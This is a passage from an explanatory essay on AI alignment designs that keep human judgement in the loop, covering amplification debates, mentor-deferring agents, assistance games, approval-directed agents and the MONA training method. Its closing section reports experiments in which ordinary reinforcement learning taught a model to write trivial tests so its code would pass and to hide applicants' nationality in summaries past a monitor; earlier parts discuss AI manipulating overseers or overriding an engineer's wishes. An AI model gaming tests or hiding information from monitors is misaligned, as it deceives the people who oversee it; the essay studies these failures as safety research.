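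Ought expected larger arguments and better instructions to help, and five steps is a very small tree. Defenders of the approach have also said they never expected a few people to solve hard problems this way without further tricks, such as reusing successful ways of splitting questions. On that view, the experiments could have strongly supported the idea but could hardly have counted against it. Even so, the optimistic case still rests mostly on argument after these experiments.

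### The infinite bureaucracy

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, renamed HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" in a self-described "uncharitable rant". He argued that people already have evidence about how it would work, from long experience of organisations in which everybody handles a small piece of a problem. In his view, these organisations go wrong even though most bureaucrats are decent people who want to help.

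One of Wentworth's reasons is unintended selection among messages. Suppose a copy of the engineer is asked for the price of concrete, but instead replies that the council urgently needs to hear about a danger upstream and attaches a gripping argument. The copy above finds it convincing and passes it on. In a tree of a million copies this will happen many times, and the messages people feel most compelled to repeat will reach the top, whether or not they are true.

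Dai, though also sceptical of HCH, doubted that the comparison with bureaucracies was fair. Economists trace much of the waste in firms and markets to people wanting different things, and copies of one person want the same things. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about twenty people who shared a goal still had plenty of trouble coordinating, because it's hard to know how much a request will burden somebody else. Another commenter supported this with a story from a shared house during the pandemic. Although they trusted each other completely, the housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about risk, until they agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid a dollar per one-in-a-million chance of infection. Dai replied that a tree with unlimited free labour could handle a lot of laborious negotiation.

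Shah replied by pointing to features that no human organisation has. All the copies run on the same model, so developers need to work out a good way of cooperating only once, whereas a company must train every employee. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that if the plan relied on it, researchers should be testing it on people now. Shah also noted that 100 rounds of amplification with two sub-questions each would approximate a group of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies that no real institution could. Wentworth saw no reason to expect a larger group to do better, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

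They agreed that a small group of copies would do better than one. Wentworth imagined a crowd of John Wentworths refusing to form a bureaucracy and instead working in small teams that talk constantly. A commenter with experience of engineering projects explained why that might be necessary. Ten people can design a better device than one, but only if their understanding of it overlaps heavily, because the best fix for a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail. Using identical copies removes conflicts of interest, but somebody still needs to have most of the problem in mind at once, which Ought's judges did not.

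### Can a machine imitate months of learning?

If fifteen minutes is too short, developers could have an AI imitate a person for longer. In a 2025 dispute, the alignment researchers Cole Wyeth and Steven Byrnes disagreed mainly about whether that can work.

Wyeth and Abram Demski proposed "adversarially robust augmentation and distillation". It starts with a person, the principal, and an AI advisor slightly smarter than the principal.

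1. The principal consults the advisor under a strict protocol, which is meant to guarantee that, on average, the advice the principal chooses to use does no harm.
2. The developers record what the two of them do together and train an imitator to do the same.
3. The imitator becomes the new principal, with a new advisor slightly smarter than itself, and the process repeats.

The protocol doesn't exist yet, but Wyeth gave an example of the reasoning behind it. You can have $6, or take a gamble in which somebody draws one of ten coded numbers and pays you $10 if a certain binary digit of the decoded number is 1. Only the advisor can break the code. If it decodes seven of the numbers and all of them pay, the gamble is worth at least $7 and you should take it. If it decodes only five, you should refuse even if all five pay, because it may be hiding five that don't, which would make the gamble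 worth $5. But if you can show that the other five were too hard even for the advisor, it can't have picked which ones to hide. Each of the five then has an even chance of paying, and the gamble is worth $7.50.

For the training step, Wyeth relied on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation learners are probably safe. Byrnes objected that imitation captures a snapshot of a person but not the way a person figures out new things over weeks and months. A human principal can learn a new field to solve a problem. If the imitator can't, Wyeth's plan loses a great deal of ability the first time the imitator replaces the person.

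Byrnes proposed a test in which AlphaZero learns chess by self-play until it reaches an Elo rating of 2500, the level of a grandmaster, and then stops. An ordinary language-model-style network is then trained on the whole record of how AlphaZero improved from 0 to 2500. The test is whether this network can continue the trend to 3500 with no further training and no self-play. A player rated 2500 would expect to score about 3 points in 1,000 games against one rated 3500. Byrnes felt strongly that the network couldn't do it.

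Wyeth at first agreed that the claim was "certainly false", but expected somebody to solve continual learning (learning that continues while a system is in use) before AI reached human level. He thought the solution would probably work for imitators too. Byrnes replied that an imitator with a separate learning method attached is no longer purely an imitator, so Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer covers it. For example, a Pac-Man program trained to imitate players who were kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if it then learned from the score.

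Wyeth had a different system in mind, one trained only to imitate, but well enough that it also learns as a person does. Once it was clear that Byrnes was asking about future imitators too, Wyeth changed the answer on chess. Wyeth now said such a system could reach a rating of 3500 if it had a chessboard to practise on and played about as many games as AlphaZero, though it wouldn't need AlphaZero's training method.

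Byrnes (2026) developed the objection in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. When AlphaZero learns, its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) change over millions of steps. A finished imitator has fixed weights, so to imitate that learning it has to reproduce the effect of those changes using only its temporary activity. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or after a month of studying a known branch of mathematics, but not Joe spending years building a field that isn't in the training data.

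Commenters pointed out that a language model can write notes to itself and read them later. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook to read. Each idea in the book depends on earlier ones, and the model's weights don't change as it reads, so he argued that its own notes would be as unintelligible to it as the book. One commenter thought that training could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself. Nobody had run the experiment, so it remains unresolved whether a model with fixed weights could learn this way.

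Byrnes also asked why Wyeth wouldn't just run a million Joes at 100 times normal speed if imitation could capture how Joe learns. Wyeth replied that no one has lived for a thousand years, so there is no right answer for a very long imitation to match, and that shorter runs would probably still fall behind other kinds of AI. Wyeth now doubts that his own plan would work as it stands, for a different reason. He thinks it is hard to keep an advisor only slightly smarter than the principal because the advisor can absorb a vast amount of calculation during training.

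### What systems trained beyond imitation have done

By late 2026 there was evidence of what AI can do when its steps don't have to be human ones. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). This hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether n true-or-false switches can be set to meet a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that the number of steps grows exponentially for every method. Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm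 for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, an algorithm in which the exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

No mathematician had found either result, so there was no human proof for a model to imitate. Developers train models like Claude on human text and then with reinforcement learning, which can take them beyond that text. The results are therefore good evidence that a strict bottleneck could greatly reduce a model's abilities, at least in mathematics. They don't weaken Byrnes's argument about pure imitation, because reinforcement learning changes the weights.

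But we can't tell from these results how much of the ability came from leaving imitation behind. The models began with the concepts, notation and methods in human writing. Alpöge, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is also somewhat like iterated amplification, because a model solves a problem slowly and training then teaches it to solve similar ones faster. A tree of imitated mathematicians with the same computing power might have found these results too, or might have found nothing.

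Mathematics is also the field where giving up human reasoning reduces safety the least, because a proof checker can score millions of attempts in training and then verify the finished proof. The river town has no such checker for its flood wall, so a model trained to propose walls would have to learn from the engineer's opinion of them. The council would not know whether that opinion was right until the river next rose.

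## How can an AI consult a model of people without being confined to it?

Developers can avoid much of that loss of ability by letting an AI reason in its own way and giving it a person, or a model of one, to consult. The AI then needs a rule for when to ask, because asking about everything would limit it to what the person could do, while asking too little may lead it to make a mistake that nobody can undo.

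### Traps

Suppose an AI runs the river town's pumps and floodgates and can hand any decision to the chief engineer. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example of why the AI needs this option. In one world, an agent earns a point on every step as long as it keeps taking action A, but if it ever takes action B, it falls into a trap and earns nothing from then on. In a second world, A and B are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by risking the trap, so no algorithm can do well in both.

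Most theoretical work on reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent can start again after a mistake. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed this way for a wide range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is acceptable in a simulation, but not in surgery or a rescue.

Researchers judge these algorithms by their regret, which is how much less reward the agent gets than the best policy would have or, in some papers, than its human mentor would have. They want the average regret per step to shrink towards zero over a long job and requests for help to become rarer.

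### Doing only what the advisor might do

Kosoy's agent can either act or delegate the decision to an advisor, whose choice it then observes. It works like this:

1. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, all equally likely. Each describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves in every situation.
2. At regular intervals, it picks one hypothesis at random, favouring the likelier ones, and plans as if that hypothesis were true.
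3. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still on the list. If the advisor would never take that action under even one of them, it delegates.
4. It updates the probabilities as it goes, and drops any hypothesis that becomes too unlikely.

For example, the AI might want to open the eastern sluice at high water when it has three hypotheses left about the engineer. Under two of them the engineer sometimes does this, and under the third the engineer never does. The AI therefore leaves the decision to the engineer. If the engineer opens the sluice, that rules out the third hypothesis, and the AI can open the sluice without asking next time.

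The rule is safe because Kosoy assumes a "sane" advisor, who never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of choosing the best long-term action. So anything the real engineer might do is safe. The AI doesn't know which hypothesis describes the real engineer, but if the true one is still on the list, an action that passes under all of them must be safe.

The cautious imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* also relies on its most restrictive model of the person, but it uses that model to copy them. Kosoy's agent uses its models of the advisor only to rule out actions, then chooses among the rest by expected reward. It can therefore outperform an advisor who is careful but unskilled. If every action were safe, even an advisor who chose at random would count as sane, and the agent would still learn to choose well.

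The theorem is about an agent that looks a certain number of steps ahead. If that horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on average regret falls to a tenth, while the number of requests grows only about tenfold. But the bound grows with the number of hypotheses, N, at least as fast as N^1.5, so a list of a million hypotheses makes it at least a billion times looser. The theorem also assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list and that there is a finite number of situations, which the agent can return to. A real river doesn't meet this last condition, because it is never in exactly the same state twice.

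### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the requirement that situations repeat and allows an infinite list of possible worlds. Its agent takes the most probable worlds until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It scores each plan by how well the plan would do in whichever of those worlds is worst for it, and follows the plan with the highest score.

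To decide whether to ask its mentor, the agent draws one possible world and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, then calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case estimate is zero.

This makes the agent wary of anything that has never happened. For example, one possible world is exactly like ours until every floodgate opens at once, after which the agent earns nothing ever again. No evidence can count against this world relative to the true one, because that event hasn't happened. If β is high enough to keep this world in the set, any plan that opens every gate at once has a worst case of zero, so the agent will choose another plan or ask the engineer.

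The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause a given event is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the prior weight of the true world and cw is the prior weight of its copy in which the event is ruinous. If cw is one in a million, keeping the risk to 1% requires a β of 99.999999%. Nobody has to describe the event in advance or even recognise it when it happens, as long as a program of limited complexity could detect it. The engineer's job is also easier than at an approval gate because, as Cohen and Hutter note, we might trust a mentor not to cause a disaster that the same mentor would fail to spot in someone else's plan.

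The guarantee covers only events that have never happened before. If the engineer leaves a gate open in a storm even once, the theorem no longer rules out the AI doing the same. The theorem also assumes that the true world is on the list and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

The agent eventually earns at least as much as its mentor, and its chance of asking the mentor for help goes to zero, though Cohen and Hutter couldn't prove how quickly. The agent can also earn more than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin on every step, with heads earning 1 point and tails half a point. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

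For harder tasks, the argument that the agent would beat a pure imitator is informal. An agent with β at 99% should use any pattern that it assigns a probability above 99% of being real. Cohen and Hutter "hesitantly" say that people miss such patterns "very often". This seems right for river data, for example, where a program can compare decades of readings that no engineer has time to study.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, found a simpler way to get similar caution. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever it expects its best plan to be worth −1 or less. It also does so at random to learn, with a probability that falls from 10% at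 step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000.

This version limits how often the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor to roughly T^(2/3) steps out of the first T, which is about 10,000 in a million before constants. The agent also never causes an event before a mentor does, provided that L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise the event and C is a constant. For an event that takes 100 bits to recognise, L must be around 10³⁰ or more. The theorem's limit on how often the agent hands over for safety grows in proportion to L, so it would then allow more than 10³⁰ handovers. No real computer can run the agent exactly.

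A more basic problem is that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that if a result is beyond all the mentors, the safety rule will stop the agent from achieving it too. In the river town, the AI can think freely about an unprecedented flood wall, but if the wall is too new, the engineer has to build it. Human ability now limits the agent's actions rather than its reasoning. More adventurous mentors would help if someone could prove them safe. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor that isn't bound by the safety rule, and that a mentor who took over afterwards might be unable to stop it.

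### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Weighing every possible world takes far too much computation. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead measure the distance between situations. Before acting, their agent looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor demonstrated the action it is considering. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor for help.

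This relies on an assumption called local generalization. Using the mentor's action from one situation in another adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a spot of 3.1 mm. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the measure of distance has to place the two spots far apart.

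The assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking its mentor goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides situations into many small sections, and the right action in one section gives no clue to the right action in the next. An agent that rarely asks gets no advice about most sections and has to guess. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and the agent makes enough of them that catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

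The result changes if the mentor's behaviour follows one of a known class of policies simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn. As runs get longer, the agent then asks the mentor for help less and less often, and its total chance of catastrophe in excess of the mentor's goes to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Their agent does nearly as well as its mentor in a world with traps, no resets and no limit on the number of situations.

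How often the agent asks for help depends on n, the number of measurements it takes to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, the bound on the share of steps with a request is T^(−1/(2n+2)) for a run of T steps. Over a million steps, this is about 3% if one measurement is enough, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. With ten measurements, the bound falls to 10% only after 10²² steps. For a town with a hundred river gauges, this guarantee would barely reduce the number of requests to its engineer. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with past records would help a lot, since their agent begins with none.

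They also assume that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to always knowing when a situation is beyond its competence. Current AI agents are poor at a related skill, noticing that they lack information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) found that leading agents completed 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information they needed, but only 4–24% when some was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it. All of them could ask, but most often they didn't, formed a wrong belief, and delivered a plausible but incorrect result.

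The skill seems to be trainable. Reinforcement learning that rewarded necessary questions and discouraged needless ones made a 32-billion-parameter model better at asking questions and finishing tasks, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of task. But missing information in a test is easier to check for than an unfamiliar danger, because nobody may know what the AI should have asked about the danger.

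### Deferring because the goal is uncertain

In an assistance game, the AI is uncertain about its goal, whereas the agents above are uncertain about the world or about what their mentor would do. The AI tries to get the person what they want, but only the person knows what that is, so the AI uses their behaviour as evidence of it. If the engineer walks past three pumps to check a fourth, the AI can infer that the fourth matters more. Stuart Russell is the best-known advocate of this approach.

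Whether the AI should defer comes down to a short calculation. Let U be how much better an action is for the person than doing nothing. The AI has only probabilities for U, while the person knows it. If the AI acts, it expects E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If it does nothing, it gets 0. If it defers, the person allows the action when U is positive and stops it otherwise, which is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The advantage of deferring over the AI's best choice by itself is

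E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0. An AI that is unsure whether an action is good therefore has its own reason to let the person stop it, so developers don't need to add a separate rule.

Suppose U is +10 if the action is good and −20 if it is bad. In the last column, consulting the person subtracts 2 points for their time.

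| AI's probability that the action is good | Best result without asking | Result of deferring | Advantage of deferring | Does it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 (does nothing) | 1 | 1 | No |
| 60% | 0 (does nothing) | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| 80% | 4 (acts) | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| 95% | 8.5 (acts) | 9.5 | 1 | No |

With these numbers, the AI asks only when its probability is between 20% and 90%. Outside that range, the answer isn't worth 2 points because the AI is sure enough without it.

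Acting without asking is fine if the AI's confidence is justified. But suppose the AI is 95% sure of actions that are good only 60% of the time. It acts without asking and expects to gain 8.5 points each time, but on average it loses 2. Asking would have gained 4 points on average, 6 from the good actions minus 2 for asking. The AI's overconfidence leaves the person 6 points worse off per decision, and its calculation gives it no reason to check.

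The calculation also assumes that the person never errs. If the AI is 95% confident that the action is good but believes the engineer gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, deferring is worth 8.45 points, slightly less than acting alone. The AI therefore wouldn't ask, even if asking carried no penalty. If the engineer said no without being asked, the AI's confidence would fall to about 68%, still just above the two-thirds at which acting becomes worthwhile. It would then have a reason to go ahead against the engineer's wishes.

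Critics of assistance games call this the problem of fully updated deference. The AI defers only because it expects to learn from doing so, and it stops once it thinks it has learned enough. A defender can reply that an AI with accurate beliefs should stop at that point, but this reply works only if the AI is right about how behaviour reveals what people want. If it takes the engineer's silence for consent when the engineer is just busy, more observation will make it more confident in the wrong goal.

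The agents of Kosoy, Cohen and Hutter, and Plaut also ask for help less and less, which counts as success in their theorems. But those agents need a positive reason to act alone, such as agreement among all the hypotheses they still consider plausible, or a similar case in which the mentor took the same action. The assistance game has no such test. Its advantage is that the agent can consider what the engineer would want in a situation the engineer has never faced.

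### An imitation with an oracle

In *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas*, Dai also suggests combining a human imitation with a stronger system, an oracle, which predicts things or answers questions but takes no actions. An oracle alone needs a person to act on its output, which is slow and expensive. An imitation could do that job at machine speed, and the oracle would make up for the imitation's merely human intelligence. Dai expects the combination to remain fairly easy to make safe, but doesn't consider the idea new, because quantilizers and iterated amplification arguably combine the two already.

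The pair's safety depends on which of them makes the decisions. In one arrangement, the imitated engineer is in charge. It asks the oracle how high the river would rise behind one wall, then another, thousands of times a day before choosing. The oracle may reach its answers in ways no engineer could follow, but those answers affect the town only through what the engineer would do with them. If developers removed the imitation, nobody would question the oracle and nothing would get built. This is close to a required bottleneck, except that the engineer has a very good instrument.

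In the other arrangement, a planner is in charge and queries the imitation to predict how residents would react to losing the riverside path. The planner chooses the questions and how much weight to give the answers. If developers removed the imitation, the planner would keep working with less accurate information about what residents want. Both systems have the same two components, but only the first gets its goals from the person.

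Keeping the imitation in charge doesn't remove every danger, because the engineer may ask the oracle the wrong kind of question. If the engineer asks how high the river will rise, the town can eventually check the answer against the river. Asking which plan the engineer would find most convincing makes the oracle search for weaknesses in the engineer's judgement, much like Saunders's example of a million flood plans rated by another copy. The imitation also has to predict how the engineer would behave with an oracle, and unless the developers have records of the engineer using one, that prediction is a guess about an unfamiliar situation.

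### The case against modelling people

All of these designs give the AI some model of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argued that safety researchers should put more effort into AI without such a model.

They are mainly concerned with checking the AI's work. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and experts examine the design before anyone builds it. If the AI knows about trains and traffic but nothing about people's judgement, a design that looks good to the experts probably is good. If it also knows what experts find convincing, the design may instead look good because the AI used that knowledge. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

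Suppose, hypothetically, that half the AI's designs are good, and that the experts pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A design that passes is then 90% likely to be good. But if the AI has learned to make its bad designs just as convincing, the experts pass 90% of those too, and a design that passes is only 50% likely to be good, the same as without any review.

Leaving people out wouldn't remove this problem entirely. If developers reject flawed designs and adjust the AI until a design passes, they also select for designs that fool the experts. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure much weaker than the pressure from an AI that optimises for approval directly.

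They also worry about bugs. A programming error that reversed the goal of a puzzle-solving AI would make it bad at puzzles, but the same error in an AI with a detailed model of what people value could be far worse. An AI that understands people well is also better able to manipulate them or hide things from them. And if an AI cares about human values, someone could threaten those values to extract concessions from it.

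The two remaining concerns are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and running it could then be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". Models of people might also contain planners with their own goals, as Taylor and Christiano discussed, though Kumar and Garrabrant think the added risk is small.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it would be hard to do without human models. It's unclear how anyone would tell an AI without one what to do, because people usually leave out things they care about when they write down a goal. Even a set of puzzles contains some information about its designer, and an AI can hardly plan a transit system without some idea of what passengers are like. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should decide early whether to use human models, because a human model is worth having only if it is very good.

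An AI that only occasionally consults a separate human model might avoid some of the danger. A flood-planning AI that asks one question about the riverside path learns little about what impresses engineers. But if it can ask unlimited questions, it could learn to predict the answers, and it would then have its own human model.

### Feedback on reasoning

Two years later, Garrabrant discussed the question with Rohin Shah, who was much more hopeful about human oversight. Garrabrant's main reason for concern had changed by then. He thought that with a lot of work, researchers might learn to tell from an AI's internals whether it was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether an AI thinking about people was trying to manipulate or help them. If an AI isn't supposed to think about people at all, its overseers can recognize a violation much more easily.

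Shah replied that how much an AI models people depends mainly on its task. Developers could use iterated amplification to build an AI that is excellent at physics but knows little about people, even though people provided its training feedback.

Garrabrant answered that people in iterated amplification don't only supply knowledge of physics. They also oversee how the AI reasons, which teaches it about them whatever the task is. Shah accepted this and gave up the stronger claim. Feedback on results can be almost independent of the people who give it, but nobody knows how to judge the reasoning itself without relying on human judgement, so an AI trained on feedback about its reasoning will learn a lot about the people judging it. Shah roughly guessed that this might multiply what a physics AI knows about people by ten but add only 1% to what a marketing AI knows, since a marketing AI has to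 know about people anyway.

Feedback on reasoning is one of the main ways to keep an AI's thinking close to something people can follow. Shah would be much less interested in iterated amplification without it, and Garrabrant guessed that the method's keenest supporters would be too. If developers withhold this feedback to keep the AI ignorant of people, the AI has to learn to reason by trial and error, and may end up thinking in ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant saw an AI's knowledge of people and its opaque reasoning as different kinds of risk, wasn't sure which was worse, and wanted researchers to work on both.

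Shah thought that the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Learning from people how to reason is far easier than rediscovering it, and an AI that knows little about people might not stay that way. A physics AI only somewhat smarter than people would probably be safer if it knew little about them. But a vastly smarter one with goals of its own might want more resources, investigate what stood in its way, and quickly learn about people without any of the training meant to make it helpful to them.

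Shah's argument seems stronger for AI that must act in the world over a long period, and Garrabrant's for AI with a narrow technical job and a measurable result. Shah would also like developers to favour work such as physics and engineering over sales and marketing. The town's flood defences involve both kinds of work. An AI could calculate how high the water will rise without knowing anything about the residents, but it would need to know about them to work out whether they would rather have a higher wall or keep their view of the river.

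## Is it enough for human judgement to approve each action or verdict?

An approval gate is appealing because it lets the AI reason freely while a human checks the result. But a person who can't follow the reasoning has to judge the result by how it looks. Researchers have tried to address this by imagining a judge with more time, breaking the work into steps small enough to judge, and having a second AI look for faults.

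### Choosing what the overseer would rate highest

Christiano set out the simplest version in *Approval directed agents*. The agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. The overseer doesn't have to be present, because the agent predicts the ratings.

An imitator has to find an action that the person would have produced, but an approval-directed agent only needs one that the person would recognise as good. As an imitator, the robot that could stack blocks only slowly dropped the pile every time. An approval-directed robot would stack them slowly, because any sensible overseer would rate that above dropping them.

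The overseer's ability still limits how well the agent can perform. In chess, the agent plays moves the overseer thinks are good, whether or not they are. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by giving the hypothetical overseer more time and help, and by having the overseer rate smaller decisions too, such as which lines of play to examine. If careful thought guided billions of such decisions, the agent might play far better than the overseer.

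How cautiously the agent acts depends heavily on how the overseer rates actions. Suppose the agent is about to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so the agent drives. Christiano suggests penalising needless caution only slightly. If turning back from a sound bridge earns 0.995, its expected rating is about 0.995, which is higher than the 0.99 for driving, so the agent turns back.

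Careless ratings should do less damage than a badly chosen goal. If the overseer barely looks at the options, Christiano expects the agent to work carelessly too, which people would soon notice. But an agent with the wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem.

But an agent that looks for the highest rating may also find actions that score well only because the overseer misjudges them, as in Saunders's example of the million flood plans. Rating small actions one at a time leaves less room for such misjudgments than rating long plans, but doesn't rule them out.

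Christiano answers by applying the same rule inside the agent. It would perform a calculation because the overseer would approve of that calculation, not because the result would earn a high rating. No overseer would approve of searching for mistakes in the overseer's own judgement, so the agent wouldn't do it, and it could earn high ratings only "for approved reasons".

If the overseer rates only the program's actions, any reasoning can pass, including a search for the overseer's blind spots, as long as the resulting actions look good. Rating the reasoning too makes human judgement close to a required bottleneck again, but the overseer can't rate every step. Predicting what the overseer would approve of is itself a calculation, so at some level the program has to follow instructions or learned habits that nobody rates individually.

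### An imagined judge inside the AI

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (March 2026), Byrnes tried to separate the idea of approval-directed agents from iterated amplification (IDA), Christiano's method of building them. Byrnes doubts that IDA would ever produce a very powerful AI, but he still sees promise in approval-directed agents.

He starts from a comparison that the alignment researcher Abram Demski drew in 2018. An AI that tries to maximise the output of a scoring program may rewrite the program to give higher scores. If it scores its plans with the current program, the plan to rewrite the program generally scores badly. Similarly, an AI that tries to maximise a person's future approval may manipulate that person. If it scores its plans by what the person would think of them now, a plan to brainwash that person scores badly.

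Demski also raised two problems, which Byrnes spells out. The first is that a learned model has to do the checking in place of a real person, and the model may be wrong. A real person couldn't keep up, because even someone going about an ordinary day considers millions of plans a year, and an AI doing important work might need billions or trillions of checks. The second is that the model checks plans as part of the AI's thinking, so the AI is held back by what the simulated person doesn't know. In Byrnes's example, an AI inventing futuristic nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The simulated person doesn't know what these are, so can't judge whether the plan is any good.

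One commenter proposed rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated person understands well enough to rerun the experiments. The AI must have built the strange concept out of other concepts, which may be easier to follow. If the concept is nonsense, like the "torsion fields" of pseudoscience, the person should reject the plan anyway. This could work for ideas that a patient expert can work through in an afternoon. It looks less promising for concepts that take years of practice to grasp, like the skills that Harth thought a tree of people couldn't acquire. Rewarding the AI for being understood also rewards it for making people feel that they understand.

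Byrnes himself looks to human pride. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest, but as soon as Alex thinks of this plan, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled, which counts against it. The imagined person doesn't need to understand Alex's work. Byrnes says in the comments that admiring Jesus or a cartoon character might affect how someone conducts research in string theory, though neither could evaluate the theory.

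This avoids the nanotechnology problem by requiring less of the judge. An imagined engineer could veto "hide the test results from the council" without understanding the tests, but wouldn't notice that an honest and well-meant design would flood the next village. Another commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is good. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for building safe AI. He offers the human case as evidence that a generally intelligent mind can have this kind of motivation, but that doesn't show how to build it into a machine.

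### Rewarding one step at a time

Even an overseer who judges every action correctly can miss the combined effect of several actions. Suppose the town's AI writes the safety test for the flood wall, then designs a wall to pass it. An easier test gives the wall a higher score, and ordinary reinforcement learning credits part of that score to the AI's earlier step of writing the test, so the AI learns to write easy tests.

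Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to remove this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

r_i + E[r_(i+1) + r_(i+2) + … + r_T],

which is the reward for that step plus the expected rewards for all later steps. (Later rewards may count for somewhat less.) MONA drops the later rewards and favours the action with the highest value of

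r_i + A_i,

where A_i is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the job. The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what happens next. An easy safety test therefore gains nothing from the wall that later passes it, and earns only what the engineer thinks of it as a test.

The engineer's foresight is the bottleneck in this design. The AI can use any reasoning to find its next step, and may foresee consequences that the engineer can't, but training doesn't reward it for acting on them. For example, if the AI proposes the low wall with a gap that lets floodwater into the sports ground, the engineer will give it a good rating only after seeing why a gap would help. Otherwise the proposal will get a bad rating, however well the finished defences would have worked.

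Farquhar and colleagues also analysed the incentives formally and found that an ordinary agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the immediate situation and its two immediate rewards. One of those rewards is the overseer's approval.

### What MONA prevented in experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards within each.

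In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

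The loan experiment tested whether a model would pass itself a hidden message. The model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the application. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the "right" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 point and a wrong one scored −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

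The MONA model scored about 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher, although a monitor that read the summaries found almost no mention of nationality. This second model had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, its score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed.

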